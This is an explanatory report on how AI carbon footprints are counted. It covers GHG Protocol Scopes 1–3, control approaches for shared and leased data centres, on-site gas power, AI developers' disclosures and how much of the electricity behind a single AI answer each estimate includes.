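# Reporting standards for AI carbon footprints: system boundaries, Scope 1–3 emissions and location- versus market-based emission factors

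## What does a carbon report count, and what are Scopes 1, 2 and 3?

The carbon footprint of an AI system is an estimate of the greenhouse gases emitted by building and running it. Companies rarely measure these gases directly. Some come from power stations and others from chip factories, and the company selling the product often owns neither. A carbon report therefore relies on accounting rules, which set what a company must include and how it converts records such as electricity bills into tonnes of gas. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), whose first standard was published in 2001.

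Much of the electricity used in AI powers accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by running very large amounts of data through it. Inference is each later use of the finished model, such as answering a question. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one, and AI companies often charge by the token. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, estimate that over a model's working life, inference can use as much energy as training or more. Agents, which call a model many times to finish one task, can use ten times the energy of a single answer, or far more. These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on published data, not new measurements.

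### From kilowatt-hours to CO2e

The GHG Protocol's founding standard, *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* (the Corporate Standard), covers carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three groups of industrial gases. Most of AI's total is carbon dioxide from power generation, but industrial gases also contribute. Hydrofluorocarbons leak from cooling equipment, and perfluorocarbons escape during semiconductor wafer manufacturing. To add different gases together, accountants multiply the mass of each by its global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of it causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane's value is about 28, so one tonne of methane is reported as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e).

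The basic sum has the same form for almost every source:

emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

Activity data record how much of something happened, such as litres of diesel burned, kilowatt-hours used or dollars spent. The emission factor is the amount of gas assigned to one unit of that activity. Many published factors are already in CO2e, in which case the last term drops out. If a server with eight accelerators draws 10 kilowatts for a full day, it uses 240 kilowatt-hours. That electricity counts as 96 kilograms of CO2e on a grid with an emission factor of 0.4 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and as 12 kilograms on a grid with a factor of 0.05.

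Real models differ in the same way. In the published estimates that Bahi and colleagues collect, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2e, while training BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size, took 433 megawatt-hours and emitted 24.7 tonnes. GPT-3 used three times the electricity but emitted 22 times as much CO2e, mostly because the two grids differ. Dividing tonnes by megawatt-hours gives an emission factor of about 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for GPT-3, an average for the United States grid, and 0.057 for BLOOM, which was trained in France, where most power is nuclear.

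A company can calculate emissions from purchased electricity using an emission factor for the local grid (the location-based method) or one based on its own power contracts and certificates (the market-based method). The two methods can give very different totals.

### Where the rules came from

The GHG Protocol began as a partnership between the World Resources Institute, a US environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a Geneva-based coalition of large companies. According to GHG Protocol's *About Us* page, managers from the two organisations agreed in late 1997 to work on a common method, and in 1998 the institute and companies including BP and General Motors published a report calling for standardised measurement. The Corporate Standard followed in 2001, and its second edition, from 2004, is still current. Separate documents on the value chain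 (2011) and on purchased energy (2015) extend it.

The two founders still convene the partnership. A secretariat does the daily work, technical working groups draft proposals, an Independent Standards Board approves the content and a Steering Committee ratifies it. In September 2025 the GHG Protocol partnered with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a parallel standard for company inventories, ISO 14064-1. The two bodies are merging their rules into a single revised text, which they expect to publish in late 2028.

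The GHG Protocol cannot require anyone to report. Its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) traces how its standards spread, first through voluntary schemes and then through law. The main voluntary scheme was CDP, a platform for disclosing environmental data, where 97% of disclosing S&P 500 companies used GHG Protocol standards in 2023. IFRS S2, an international accounting standard on climate, requires companies to disclose emissions in accordance with the Corporate Standard, and more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting IFRS S2 or have proposed to. Under European Union reporting rules, companies must consider the GHG Protocol's principles and requirements. California's Senate Bill 253 requires disclosure of Scopes 1, 2 and 3, categories that come from the Corporate Standard. The standard now has legal force in many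 places, although it was written to be neutral between policies.

### The three scopes

The scopes sort emissions by the reporting company's relation to the source.

Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls. At a data centre, these include exhaust from on-site gas turbines and backup diesel generators, and refrigerant that leaks from the cooling plant.

Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that the company buys and uses. These emissions occur at somebody else's power station, but the data centre's operator reports them because it used the power.

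Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, from manufacturing the servers to customers' use of what the company sells. Reporting Scope 3 is optional under the Corporate Standard, but compulsory for any company that also claims to follow the GHG Protocol's 2011 *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*.

An example in the Scope 3 Standard follows one batch of electricity through four companies. A coal mine emits 5 tonnes of CO2e in digging and transporting coal. A power station burns the coal, emits 100 tonnes and produces 100 megawatt-hours. A utility buys all of it, loses 10 megawatt-hours in its wires and delivers 90 to a customer. With a data centre as that customer, the four reports look like this, in tonnes of CO2e:

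| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Power station | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Data centre | 0 | 90 | 15 | 105 |

Actual emissions were 105 tonnes, but each of the four companies correctly reports 105, so their reports add up to 420. The GHG Protocol defines Scopes 1 and 2 so that two companies do not claim the same tonne within the same scope, and the Scope 1 column adds up to 105. Scope 3 allows double counting because it is meant to show each company all the emissions it might influence. In the AI industry, a chip maker, a cloud company, an AI developer and the developer's customers can all report the emissions from one accelerator's electricity, so the sum of their full footprints is a poor measure of AI's total emissions.

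Which scope an emission falls under depends on who runs the machines. In the usual reading, given in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), training and inference in a company's own data centres fall under Scopes 1 and 2, while work it sends to an outside cloud provider falls under its Scope 3.

### The parts of Scope 3 that matter for AI

Scope 3 has fifteen categories. Several, such as employee commuting and franchises, have little to do with AI. Six carry most of the weight:

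| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | Producing what the company buys | An insurer's use of a chatbot that it pays an AI company to run |
| 2. Capital goods | Producing long-lived equipment and buildings | The manufacture of accelerators that a cloud company buys |
| 3. Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extracting and transporting fuel, and power lost in the grid | Gas extraction for the power station that supplies a data centre |
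| 8. Upstream leased assets | Running assets the company rents, if they are outside its Scopes 1 and 2 | A developer's servers in a rented hall |
| 11. Use of sold products | Energy that products use after sale | Electricity that a chip maker's accelerators will draw at its customers' sites |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Running assets the company owns and rents out, if they are outside its Scopes 1 and 2 | Tenants' electricity in a landlord's data centre |

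For most organisations, emissions from AI will fall under Category 1, since far more of them buy AI than build it. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, places purchased inference in this category and finds that companies in practice either leave it out or estimate its emissions from how much they spent on it.

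For Categories 1, 2 and 3, the GHG Protocol's Scope 3 Standard requires companies to count emissions back to the extraction of raw materials. For leased assets, it requires only the emissions from the energy used to run them, and counting those from manufacturing is optional. A company that buys a rack of servers must therefore count the emissions from manufacturing it, while a company that rents the same rack and reports it under Category 8 can leave them out.

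One year's Scope 3 total can also include emissions from earlier and later years. A company counts the whole manufacturing footprint of a new server in the year it buys the server, even though its financial accounts spread the cost over several years. Under Category 11, a chip maker counts the emissions it expects from its chips over their whole working lives, and reports them all in the year it sells the chips.

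Whether a company's emissions appear to rise or fall can depend on which scopes are counted, as Google's figures for 2025 show. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), by Google's chief sustainability officer, announced that the company had cut its operational emissions by 2%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported on the same day, from the same environmental report, that emissions had reached a record. Both were right, because the 2% fall was in Scopes 1 and 2, while Scope 3 rose significantly. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* explains that Google credited the fall to its purchases of clean energy, even though its electricity use rose 37% that year. Scope 3 rose largely because the company was building AI infrastructure so quickly.

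### Three kinds of account

A scope describes a company's relationship to an emissions source, so an AI model has no scopes. Emissions from the electricity a chip factory buys are Scope 2 for the chip maker and Scope 3 for the cloud company that buys the chips. Writing on AI is often unclear about this. Bahi and colleagues, for instance, label each phase of an AI system's life with its "dominant GHG scope", but such a label holds only after one has decided which company's emissions to count. Three kinds of account, used to answer different questions, underlie this confusion. A hypothetical data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that averages 0.3 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour.

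A company inventory measures how much a company and its value chain emitted in a year, under rules set by the Corporate Standard and ISO 14064-1. The data centre's operator would enter 30,000 tonnes under Scope 2 by the location-based method, then add emissions from its generators, new servers and other sources. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, publishes figures of this kind with a letter from a reviewer, who checked the 2025 numbers against the GHG Protocol's criteria and found no need for material changes. Such a review tests whether a company followed the rules, but it does not make the company's figures comparable with those of its rivals. The Scope 3 Standard is meant for tracking one company over time, and according to its text, differences between companies may come from their methods or their size.

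A product footprint measures the emissions from one unit of a product over its life cycle. ISO 14040 and 14044 govern life-cycle assessment, which also covers water, land use and toxicity. ISO 14067 and the GHG Protocol's Product Standard cover only greenhouse gases. For AI, the unit might be a whole model, a million tokens or one answer. If the imaginary data centre produces 100 billion answers a year, its electricity accounts for 0.3 grams of CO2e per answer. A fuller footprint adds a share of the emissions from hardware and training. Kim and colleagues describe one approach, which divides the training emissions by all the requests the model will ever handle and so requires a forecast of demand. A footprint also needs a boundary. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) includes everything from hardware manufacturing through inference but excludes the user's phone or laptop, because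 that electricity belongs to the user's own Scope 2.

Companies can use product footprints in their inventories, and the Scope 3 Standard encourages this. For example, a customer can use an AI company's emissions per million tokens as the emission factor when calculating its own Category 1 emissions. Deriving a product footprint from an inventory is riskier, because dividing an AI company's yearly total by its number of answers includes emissions from staff travel, unrelated products and servers bought for next year's customers in the figure for each answer.

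A consequential estimate gives the change in total emissions caused by a decision. The analyst compares what happens with a baseline, a hypothetical world without that decision. Suppose that without the data centre some gas plants would have run less, and that those plants emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The decision to build then added 40,000 tonnes a year, although the inventory shows 30,000. The inventory is correct by its own rules, which divide a grid's existing emissions among its users and do not account for which plants run more to supply a new user.

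Consequential estimates can also be negative, for example when software helps a customer burn less fuel, and AI companies have an obvious interest in such results. The GHG Protocol has had a separate standard for these calculations since 2005. According to the GHG Protocol's development plan, a company may publish the result beside its inventory but may not subtract avoided emissions from its Scope 1 or Scope 3 totals.

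## Whose emissions are they when a model runs in another company's data centre?

A company's emissions inventory starts with what the GHG Protocol calls the organisational boundary, which defines the operations that count as the company's own. This boundary determines whether emissions fall under the company's Scopes 1 and 2 or its Scope 3. It is easy to draw when one company owns the building and the servers and runs its own models on them, but in AI several companies often share these roles.

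For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will lease data centres under long-term agreements from Theseus Infrastructure, a venture announced in August 2026 that will develop and operate them (Macquarie, 2026). GIC, a Singaporean state investor, and funds run by Macquarie, an Australian asset manager, will own the venture. The electricity used in those buildings could fall under Anthropic's Scope 2 or Scope 3, depending on who runs the servers and cooling and which of three accounting approaches Anthropic chooses.

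### Equity share, financial control and operational control

Under the equity share approach, a company counts emissions from an operation in proportion to how much of it the company owns. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions from any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions from any operation where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies. The Corporate Standard allows all three, and a company must state which it uses.

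Suppose two companies build a data centre together, and its electricity accounts for 30,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. Company A owns 40% and runs the site. Company B owns 60% and includes the venture in its consolidated financial statements. Their Scope 2 entries, in tonnes, would be:

| Approach | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Financial control | 0 | 30,000 |
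| Operational control | 30,000 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 30,000 tonnes only because both companies use the same approach, which they don't have to do. If A uses operational control and B uses financial control, both report the full 30,000 tonnes under Scope 2. If they make the opposite choices, neither reports any under Scope 2. Each would then report its ownership share as an investment under Scope 3, if it reports Scope 3 emissions.

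The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes operational control as the most common choice, because it usually best fits what an organisation feels responsible for. Only 2% of the companies that disclosed emissions through CDP in 2023 used equity share, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress report on the next edition of the Corporate Standard. The draft of that edition drops equity share and recommends financial control, redefined so that an inventory covers the same entities as the company's financial statements. Companies could still choose operational control if they explained why. A company using financial control would also report, separately from its total, any emissions over which it has only operational control, if leaving them out would give an incomplete picture.

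The argument for the change is that it would make companies' emissions reports easier to compare, since auditors already check which entities belong in a company's accounts. This is harder to apply to AI because companies rent so much of the equipment, and their accounts may show little about who decides how heavily a rented server is used.

### Rented buildings and shared halls

The current rules distinguish finance leases from operating leases. In a finance lease, the tenant takes on most of the risks and rewards of ownership, and the asset counts as the tenant's own under all three approaches. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rental. A tenant that uses the operational control approach generally counts electricity in a building leased this way as Scope 2. A tenant that uses financial control or equity share leaves the building outside its boundary and reports the same electricity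 under Scope 3, Category 8 (upstream leased assets).

Financial accounting has since moved most leases onto tenants' balance sheets, so the GHG Protocol has to decide whether tenants should also count the emissions from leased assets in Scopes 1 and 2. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a July 2026 debate on this among the experts drafting the new edition. They considered tying Scopes 1 and 2 to the balance sheet, tying them to the right to use the asset regardless of the balance sheet, or letting the rule depend on the company's control approach. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 preferred the balance sheet, 9 the right of use and 12 the third option, and 8 abstained.

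Supporters of the balance-sheet rule argued that it would make inventories easier to prepare and compare. Critics pointed out that accounting rules exempt short leases, so a tenant could run a hall of rented servers for several months and report none of their electricity under Scope 2. One member warned that companies could cut their reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions by renting what they used to own, with no change in actual emissions. Others answered that the emissions would generally still appear in Scope 3, although Scope 3 gets less scrutiny and many companies omit parts of it. The draft edition would make Scope 3 compulsory, which partly answers that objection.

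Another member asked how to treat an asset with an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user, a common arrangement in AI. The GHG Protocol's staff postponed the question until the group settles the general rule. The GHG Protocol plans to consult the public on the new standard in the second quarter of 2027 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

Emissions are harder still to assign in a colocation data centre, a shared building whose operator provides power and cooling while customers install and run their own servers. BSR's *GHG Emissions Accounting, Renewable Energy Purchases, and Zero-Carbon Reporting* (2017), a working paper from a sustainable-business network, found that customers usually sign service contracts, so the guidance on leases does not apply. The rules also do not make clear who has operational control. The customer decides what the servers do, but the operator usually holds the contract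 with the electricity utility.

After more than a year of consultation with the World Resources Institute, BSR recommended splitting the electricity between customer and operator. The customer would count the electricity its servers use as Scope 2, and the operator would count the electricity used for cooling and power equipment as its own Scope 2. The hypothetical data centre from the previous section uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that averages 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If the servers use 80,000 megawatt-hours and the cooling and power equipment use 20,000, the customers would report 24,000 tonnes under Scope 2 and the operator would report 6,000.

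Customers' share of the overhead goes in their Scope 3. They can estimate it from the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Here the PUE is 1.25, so each megawatt-hour the servers use adds 0.25 megawatt-hours of overhead.

Data centre operators disagree on this split. Equinix's *Sustainability Tool Methodology*, which covers about 270 data centres, applies operational control with the opposite result. Because Equinix controls the power purchased at its sites, it counts all of that power in its own Scope 2, including the electricity its customers' servers use. Outside reviewers verify Equinix's figures. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported that many similar operators put the servers' electricity in Scope 3, on the grounds that tenants own the machines and bear the energy costs.

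A customer that rents space from many operators therefore encounters both practices. In *Strengthening Our Emissions Accounting Process*, Hines (2025) describes this from inside Akamai, which runs servers in other firms' data centres around the world. In her account, the differences mainly lead both parties to count the same emissions, or neither to count them.

Clean-power claims give companies a commercial interest in this question. If an operator and its customer both count the same electricity as Scope 2, only the one that holds the clean-energy certificates may report it as zero-carbon under the market-based method. BSR wrote its paper for a group of colocation customers who wanted to claim zero-carbon electricity using power their operators had bought.

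### One data centre in five inventories

The same 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity can appear in the emissions inventories of several companies. Suppose a landlord owns a building and leases all of it to a cloud company. The cloud company fills it with servers, runs them and the cooling, and pays the electricity bill. An AI developer rents all the computing capacity as a cloud service and uses it only to answer customers' requests. A bank buys 1% of those answers.

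Making the accelerators emitted 8,000 tonnes of CO2e, and they will last five years. The chip maker designed them and paid an outside factory to produce them. For simplicity, the accelerators draw all of the servers' electricity, the grid does not change, and every company uses operational control and the location-based method. In the year the cloud company buys the accelerators, the entries in tonnes of CO2e are:

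| Company | Electricity | Making the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 30,000 in Scope 3, Category 13 (downstream leased assets) | None |
| Cloud company | 30,000 in Scope 2 | 8,000 in Scope 3, Category 2 (capital goods) |
| AI developer | 30,000 in Scope 3, Category 1 (purchased services) | 1,600 in Scope 3, Category 1 |
| Bank | 300 in Scope 3, Category 1 | 16 in Scope 3, Category 1 |
| Chip maker | 120,000 in Scope 3, Category 11 (use of sold products) | 8,000 in Scope 3, Category 1 |

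The cloud company bought the equipment, so it reports the whole manufacturing footprint. The developer bought a year of service, so it reports a fifth of that footprint, and the bank reports 1% of the developer's share. The chip maker's 120,000 tonnes are the emissions from five years of electricity use at 24,000 tonnes a year, excluding cooling.

The electricity entries add up to 210,300 tonnes, seven times the emissions the data centre's electricity caused that year. The manufacturing entries add up to 17,616 tonnes, although only 8,000 tonnes were emitted.

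The GHG Protocol accepts this repetition because each company can reduce the same emissions in a different way. The landlord can install more efficient cooling, and the cloud company can switch off idle servers or build its next site on a cleaner grid. The developer can use a smaller model for easy questions. The bank can ask fewer questions or choose a supplier whose model uses less energy per answer. The chip maker can design accelerators that do more work per kilowatt-hour. If the rules assigned each tonne to only one company, the other four would see no reduction in their own inventories when they helped to avoid it.

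Because of this repetition, an estimate for the whole AI industry has to start from the machines, counting each data centre's electricity use and each accelerator's manufacture once. Adding up only the Scope 2 entries also works in this example, since only the cloud company has one, but only if all the companies agree about who controls what.

The developer and the cloud company may disagree about who controls the servers. If the developer rents the same servers for its exclusive use, installs its own software and decides when they run, it could reasonably claim operational control and move their 24,000 tonnes into its own Scope 2. The cloud company would then keep 6,000 tonnes for the cooling in Scope 2 and report the servers' electricity as a downstream leased asset. If the cloud company disagrees and leaves its inventory unchanged, the two companies' Scope 2 entries add up to 54,000 tonnes,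 even though the electricity use is the same. If the cloud company moves the servers out of its Scope 2 while the developer still treats them as a purchased service, the total for that same electricity use falls to 6,000 tonnes.

### Gas turbines on the site

So far the electricity has come from the grid, but a growing number of developers plan to generate power at the data centre itself. This is called "behind-the-meter" power because it never passes through the utility's meter. Developers want to do this mainly because connecting a data centre to the US grid can take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*.

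Generating electricity from gas on site can change the scope of the emissions as well as the amount. Suppose gas turbines that emit 0.5 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour replace the grid supply in the five-company example. The site's electricity now causes 50,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If the cloud company owns and runs the turbines, it reports all of this under Scope 1 and has no Scope 2 emissions from electricity. If an energy company owns the turbines and sells the power to the cloud company, the 50,000 tonnes are Scope 1 for the energy company and Scope 2 for the cloud company.

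Both arrangements exist, along with some in between. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that tracks data centres, counted more than 5 gigawatts of behind-the-meter capacity that Microsoft had signed for in 2026. A deal with the oil company Chevron accounted for 2.7 gigawatts of this, and leases of finished data centres from companies such as Crusoe accounted for well over 2 gigawatts. For the leased sites, the scope again depends on who controls the site.

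The data centre's customers need an emission factor for their own inventories. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that grid averages leave this power out because it never enters the grid, and that there is no established way yet to pass its carbon intensity on to business customers. In the example, the emissions from the bank's share of the electricity are now 500 tonnes. If nobody tells the bank about the turbines, it will probably apply the grid average and report 300.

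Cleanview, a US market-intelligence firm, has counted the projects using permits, company filings and satellite images. By February 2026 it had identified 46 planned data centres that would generate their own power, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, or roughly 30% of all planned US data-centre capacity. Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026) reported from the same research that nearly 75% of the generating equipment was for natural gas. By mid-2026, Thomas's updated *Bypassing the Grid* had raised the count to 59 sites and about 90 gigawatts, or more than 25% of planned capacity.

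Most of this capacity has not been built. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating in mid-2026 and about 1% of the total was under construction, while 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported similar results in March from a separate count by the research company BloombergNEF, which found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running at data centres worldwide and about 114 gigawatts planned, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States.

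The Colossus 1 and 2 data centres near Memphis had 1,498 megawatts of working gas turbines, three-quarters of the capacity that Thomas found in operation. xAI built the data centres, which now belong to SpaceX's AI business. If the turbines ran at half their capacity on average and emitted 0.5 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 3.3 million tonnes a year. Those emissions are SpaceX's Scope 1 to the extent that it controls the turbines. Anthropic pays SpaceX billions of dollars for computing capacity at Colossus, so a share of the emissions also belongs in Anthropic's inventory, most likely under Scope 3.

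### What AI developers and cloud companies disclose

Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed no greenhouse-gas emissions and published no sustainability reports by August 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX, which had already gone public, listed water scarcity as a business risk in its S-1, the document a US company files with the securities regulator before its first public share sale, but did not address emissions there. The regulator had moved to scrap its own climate disclosure rules, so SpaceX faced little federal pressure to disclose more.

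Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta report company-wide emissions. These totals also cover search, advertising, online retail and other businesses, so they do not show the emissions of any individual AI model.

The first figures from the newer developers were due under California's Senate Bill 253, which applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. It also covers their emissions outside California. The state moved the deadline for the first Scope 1 and 2 reports from August to 10 November 2026, with Scope 3 to follow in 2027, according to the law firm Sidley's *SB 253 Update* (2026). Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was measuring its footprint with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners.

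The order of those deadlines makes the organisational boundary important. Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that they could class the related emissions as Scope 3 and so put off reporting most of their footprint until 2027. Likewise, the AI developer in the five-company table uses all the computing capacity of a large data centre, but its first California report would show no emissions from that site.

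First-year reports could also contain few figures, because companies that were not already collecting emissions data in December 2024 could submit a summary of their plans instead, as JD Supra's *CARB Approves Proposed Climate Disclosure Regulations* explains. The Scope 3 stage is even less certain. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reported in November that a recent ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, could make AI's full footprint harder to track.

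Cloud providers could supply some of the missing information, since they know how much electricity their servers use. However, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* finds that they do not separate AI from general cloud computing. They do offer online tools that estimate each customer's share of the provider's emissions. The tools divide that share into the provider's Scopes 1, 2 and 3, but a customer that buys cloud computing as a service reports the whole amount under its own Scope 3.

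Llopis-Garcia compared the three largest providers' tools and found that none broke down AI use by model as of October 2026. Google's comes closest, with separate lines for Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models, and for the Gemini API, through which customers' software calls Google's own models. Microsoft's newer tool, Azure Carbon Optimization, reports emissions for individual cloud resources, such as a single rented server. Amazon's console names only three services (computing, storage and content delivery) and groups everything else as "Other", including Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's customers use AI models. Customers who rent Amazon servers directly see their emissions under computing, whether or not they use the servers for AI.

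## How much of the electricity behind an AI answer is counted?

Cloud providers' tools show a customer's share of emissions, but not the electricity used for a single answer. AI companies and outside researchers have estimated that electricity, and their figures for similar tasks differ by a factor of ten or more. Some of this difference is real, because a long answer from a large model uses more electricity than a short one from a small model. Much of the rest depends on which equipment an estimate includes and on whether the test resembles a working service.

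These estimates are usually in watt-hours (Wh), or thousandths of a kilowatt-hour. A 100-watt television uses 1 Wh in 36 seconds.

### From the chip to the cooling plant

The narrowest estimates count only the electricity that accelerators, such as GPUs, use while working on a request. This is the easiest part to measure because GPUs have built-in power counters that software can read.

The accelerators sit in a server alongside ordinary processors and memory, together called the host, which prepare requests and move data. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark that records each component separately, found that GPUs typically account for more than 60% of a server's energy and fans for only a few percent. Researchers who cannot meter the server often assume a ratio of server energy to GPU energy. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026), for example, multiplies GPU energy by 1.25 to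 cover the rest of the server. If GPUs used only 60% of the server's energy, the right multiplier would be 1.67.

Idle machines add more electricity, because operators keep spare servers running with models already loaded to handle peak demand and equipment failures. Suppose a group of servers works 60% of the time and draws 30% of its working power when idle. For every hour of work, each server spends 40 minutes idle, which adds 20% to the energy of each answer. If the same servers worked only 20% of the time, idling would add 120%. A little-used model can therefore have a high footprint per answer even if it is efficient when running. Llopis-Garcia's method for estimating the emissions of purchased AI includes a correction for idling, called an "idle uplift".

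Some of this idle power is avoidable. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, combined 18 days of readings from 14 Nvidia H100 GPUs in a working service with controlled tests on four types of GPU. Once a program had opened a session on a GPU, the chip's clock stayed at full speed even when there were no requests, which added 26 to 67 watts per GPU. The amount of memory the model occupied made no measurable difference. Changing one driver setting removed nearly all the extra power.

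Many benchmarks miss idle power because they count energy only while the server is handling requests. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (October 2026) does this, and its main figures for ordinary GPU servers also leave out the host, power supply losses, and cooling.

The outermost layer is the building, which uses electricity for cooling and for converting and distributing power. Analysts usually account for this overhead with the PUE, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) reports an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, so 100 Wh of computing requires another 9 Wh of overhead. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) cites an industry average of about 1.56 from the Uptime Institute,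 which surveys data centres. The same computing would therefore use about 43% more electricity at an average site than at Google's.

A hall full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE, because idle servers count as computing equipment. Fans and power-supply losses inside the servers also count as computing. An estimate that multiplies GPU energy by PUE therefore leaves out the host and the idle machines.

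Together, these layers can use more electricity than the accelerators. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) reports 28 days of measurements, most taken every second, from a research data centre in Trieste with about 70 servers. For language-model inference, true consumption was 2.4 to 4.6 times what the GPU counters recorded. Part of the gap came from idle accelerators reserved for the same service. A small research site probably has more idle capacity per request than a large commercial service, so these ratios may not apply elsewhere.

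### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

The most detailed figures from a large commercial service come from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Google researchers used the company's own records of machines in service to measure the electricity behind text prompts in its AI assistant, Gemini Apps.

They first listed every model that served the assistant and matched each one to the machines running it. They then measured the power drawn by the accelerators and the host, and recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle. For each machine and hour, the calculation was:

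energy = machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE

The figure for each prompt is the sum of the results divided by the number of user prompts over a day or longer. It includes a share of the idle time because the calculation covers all the time a machine was assigned to a model.

For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

| Layer | Energy (Wh) | Running total (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
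| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The accelerators account for 58% of the total, so the full figure is about 1.7 times the accelerator energy. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* had earlier doubled GPU measurements to cover the missing layers. The ratio in Google's service is lower than that factor of two, and well below the ratios in Trieste.

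Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh, to compare with earlier studies. Both this figure and the 0.14 Wh in the table cover only active accelerators, but the 0.14 Wh is an average across Google's data centres, while the 0.10 Wh comes only from the 10% with the lowest energy per prompt. The researchers chose those sites to imitate a benchmark, in which the accelerators are kept busy.

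The gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh reflects a difference in sites as well as in boundary. Adding the other layers that the paper reports for the most efficient sites brings the 0.10 Wh to 0.17 Wh. The remaining 0.07 Wh is the difference between Google's best sites and its average. Vahdat and Dean, who announced the results for Google, described the lower figure only as one that counts active chips, so a reader of their summary could easily conclude that the boundary explains the whole gap.

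Google's published carbon footprint for the median prompt is 0.03 grams of CO2e. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams, which is 0.24 Wh multiplied by Google's market-based emission factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. That factor credits Google for the clean power it buys, so a location-based factor would produce a higher figure. The other 0.010 grams comes mostly from manufacturing the hardware.

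The study leaves out model training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. It also leaves out the network inside the data centre, which it treats as negligible for a text prompt. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* notes that the study gives no figure to support this. It also points out that the results cover only text prompts in Gemini Apps, so they exclude image and video generation, the AI features in Google Search and the models Google sells to businesses. Google did not publish the typical length of a prompt or answer, so a company cannot adjust the 0.24 Wh figure for its own use.

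Google's 2026 publications still relied on the May 2025 measurement. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) added the May 2024 baseline for Google's claim that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. The median was then 7.91 Wh, with emissions of 1.43 grams. Google repeats the claim in *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that links to its 2026 environmental report, and acknowledges there that nobody has independently verified the estimates. The press also still quotes the study. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) discussed the study's water figure in November.

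A measurement from May 2025 is a weak guide to a service in late 2026. If the median could fall 33-fold in one year, it could have changed a great deal since. Better software and chips would lower it, while longer reasoning before each answer would raise it.

### Which computing steps belong to an answer

An estimate can include every piece of equipment and still miss some of the computation behind an answer. Before a chatbot's reply appears, a small model may route the question to one of several larger models, another may screen the question for dangerous content, and a third may check the reply. A benchmark that sends questions straight to one model leaves out the electricity used by these extra steps.

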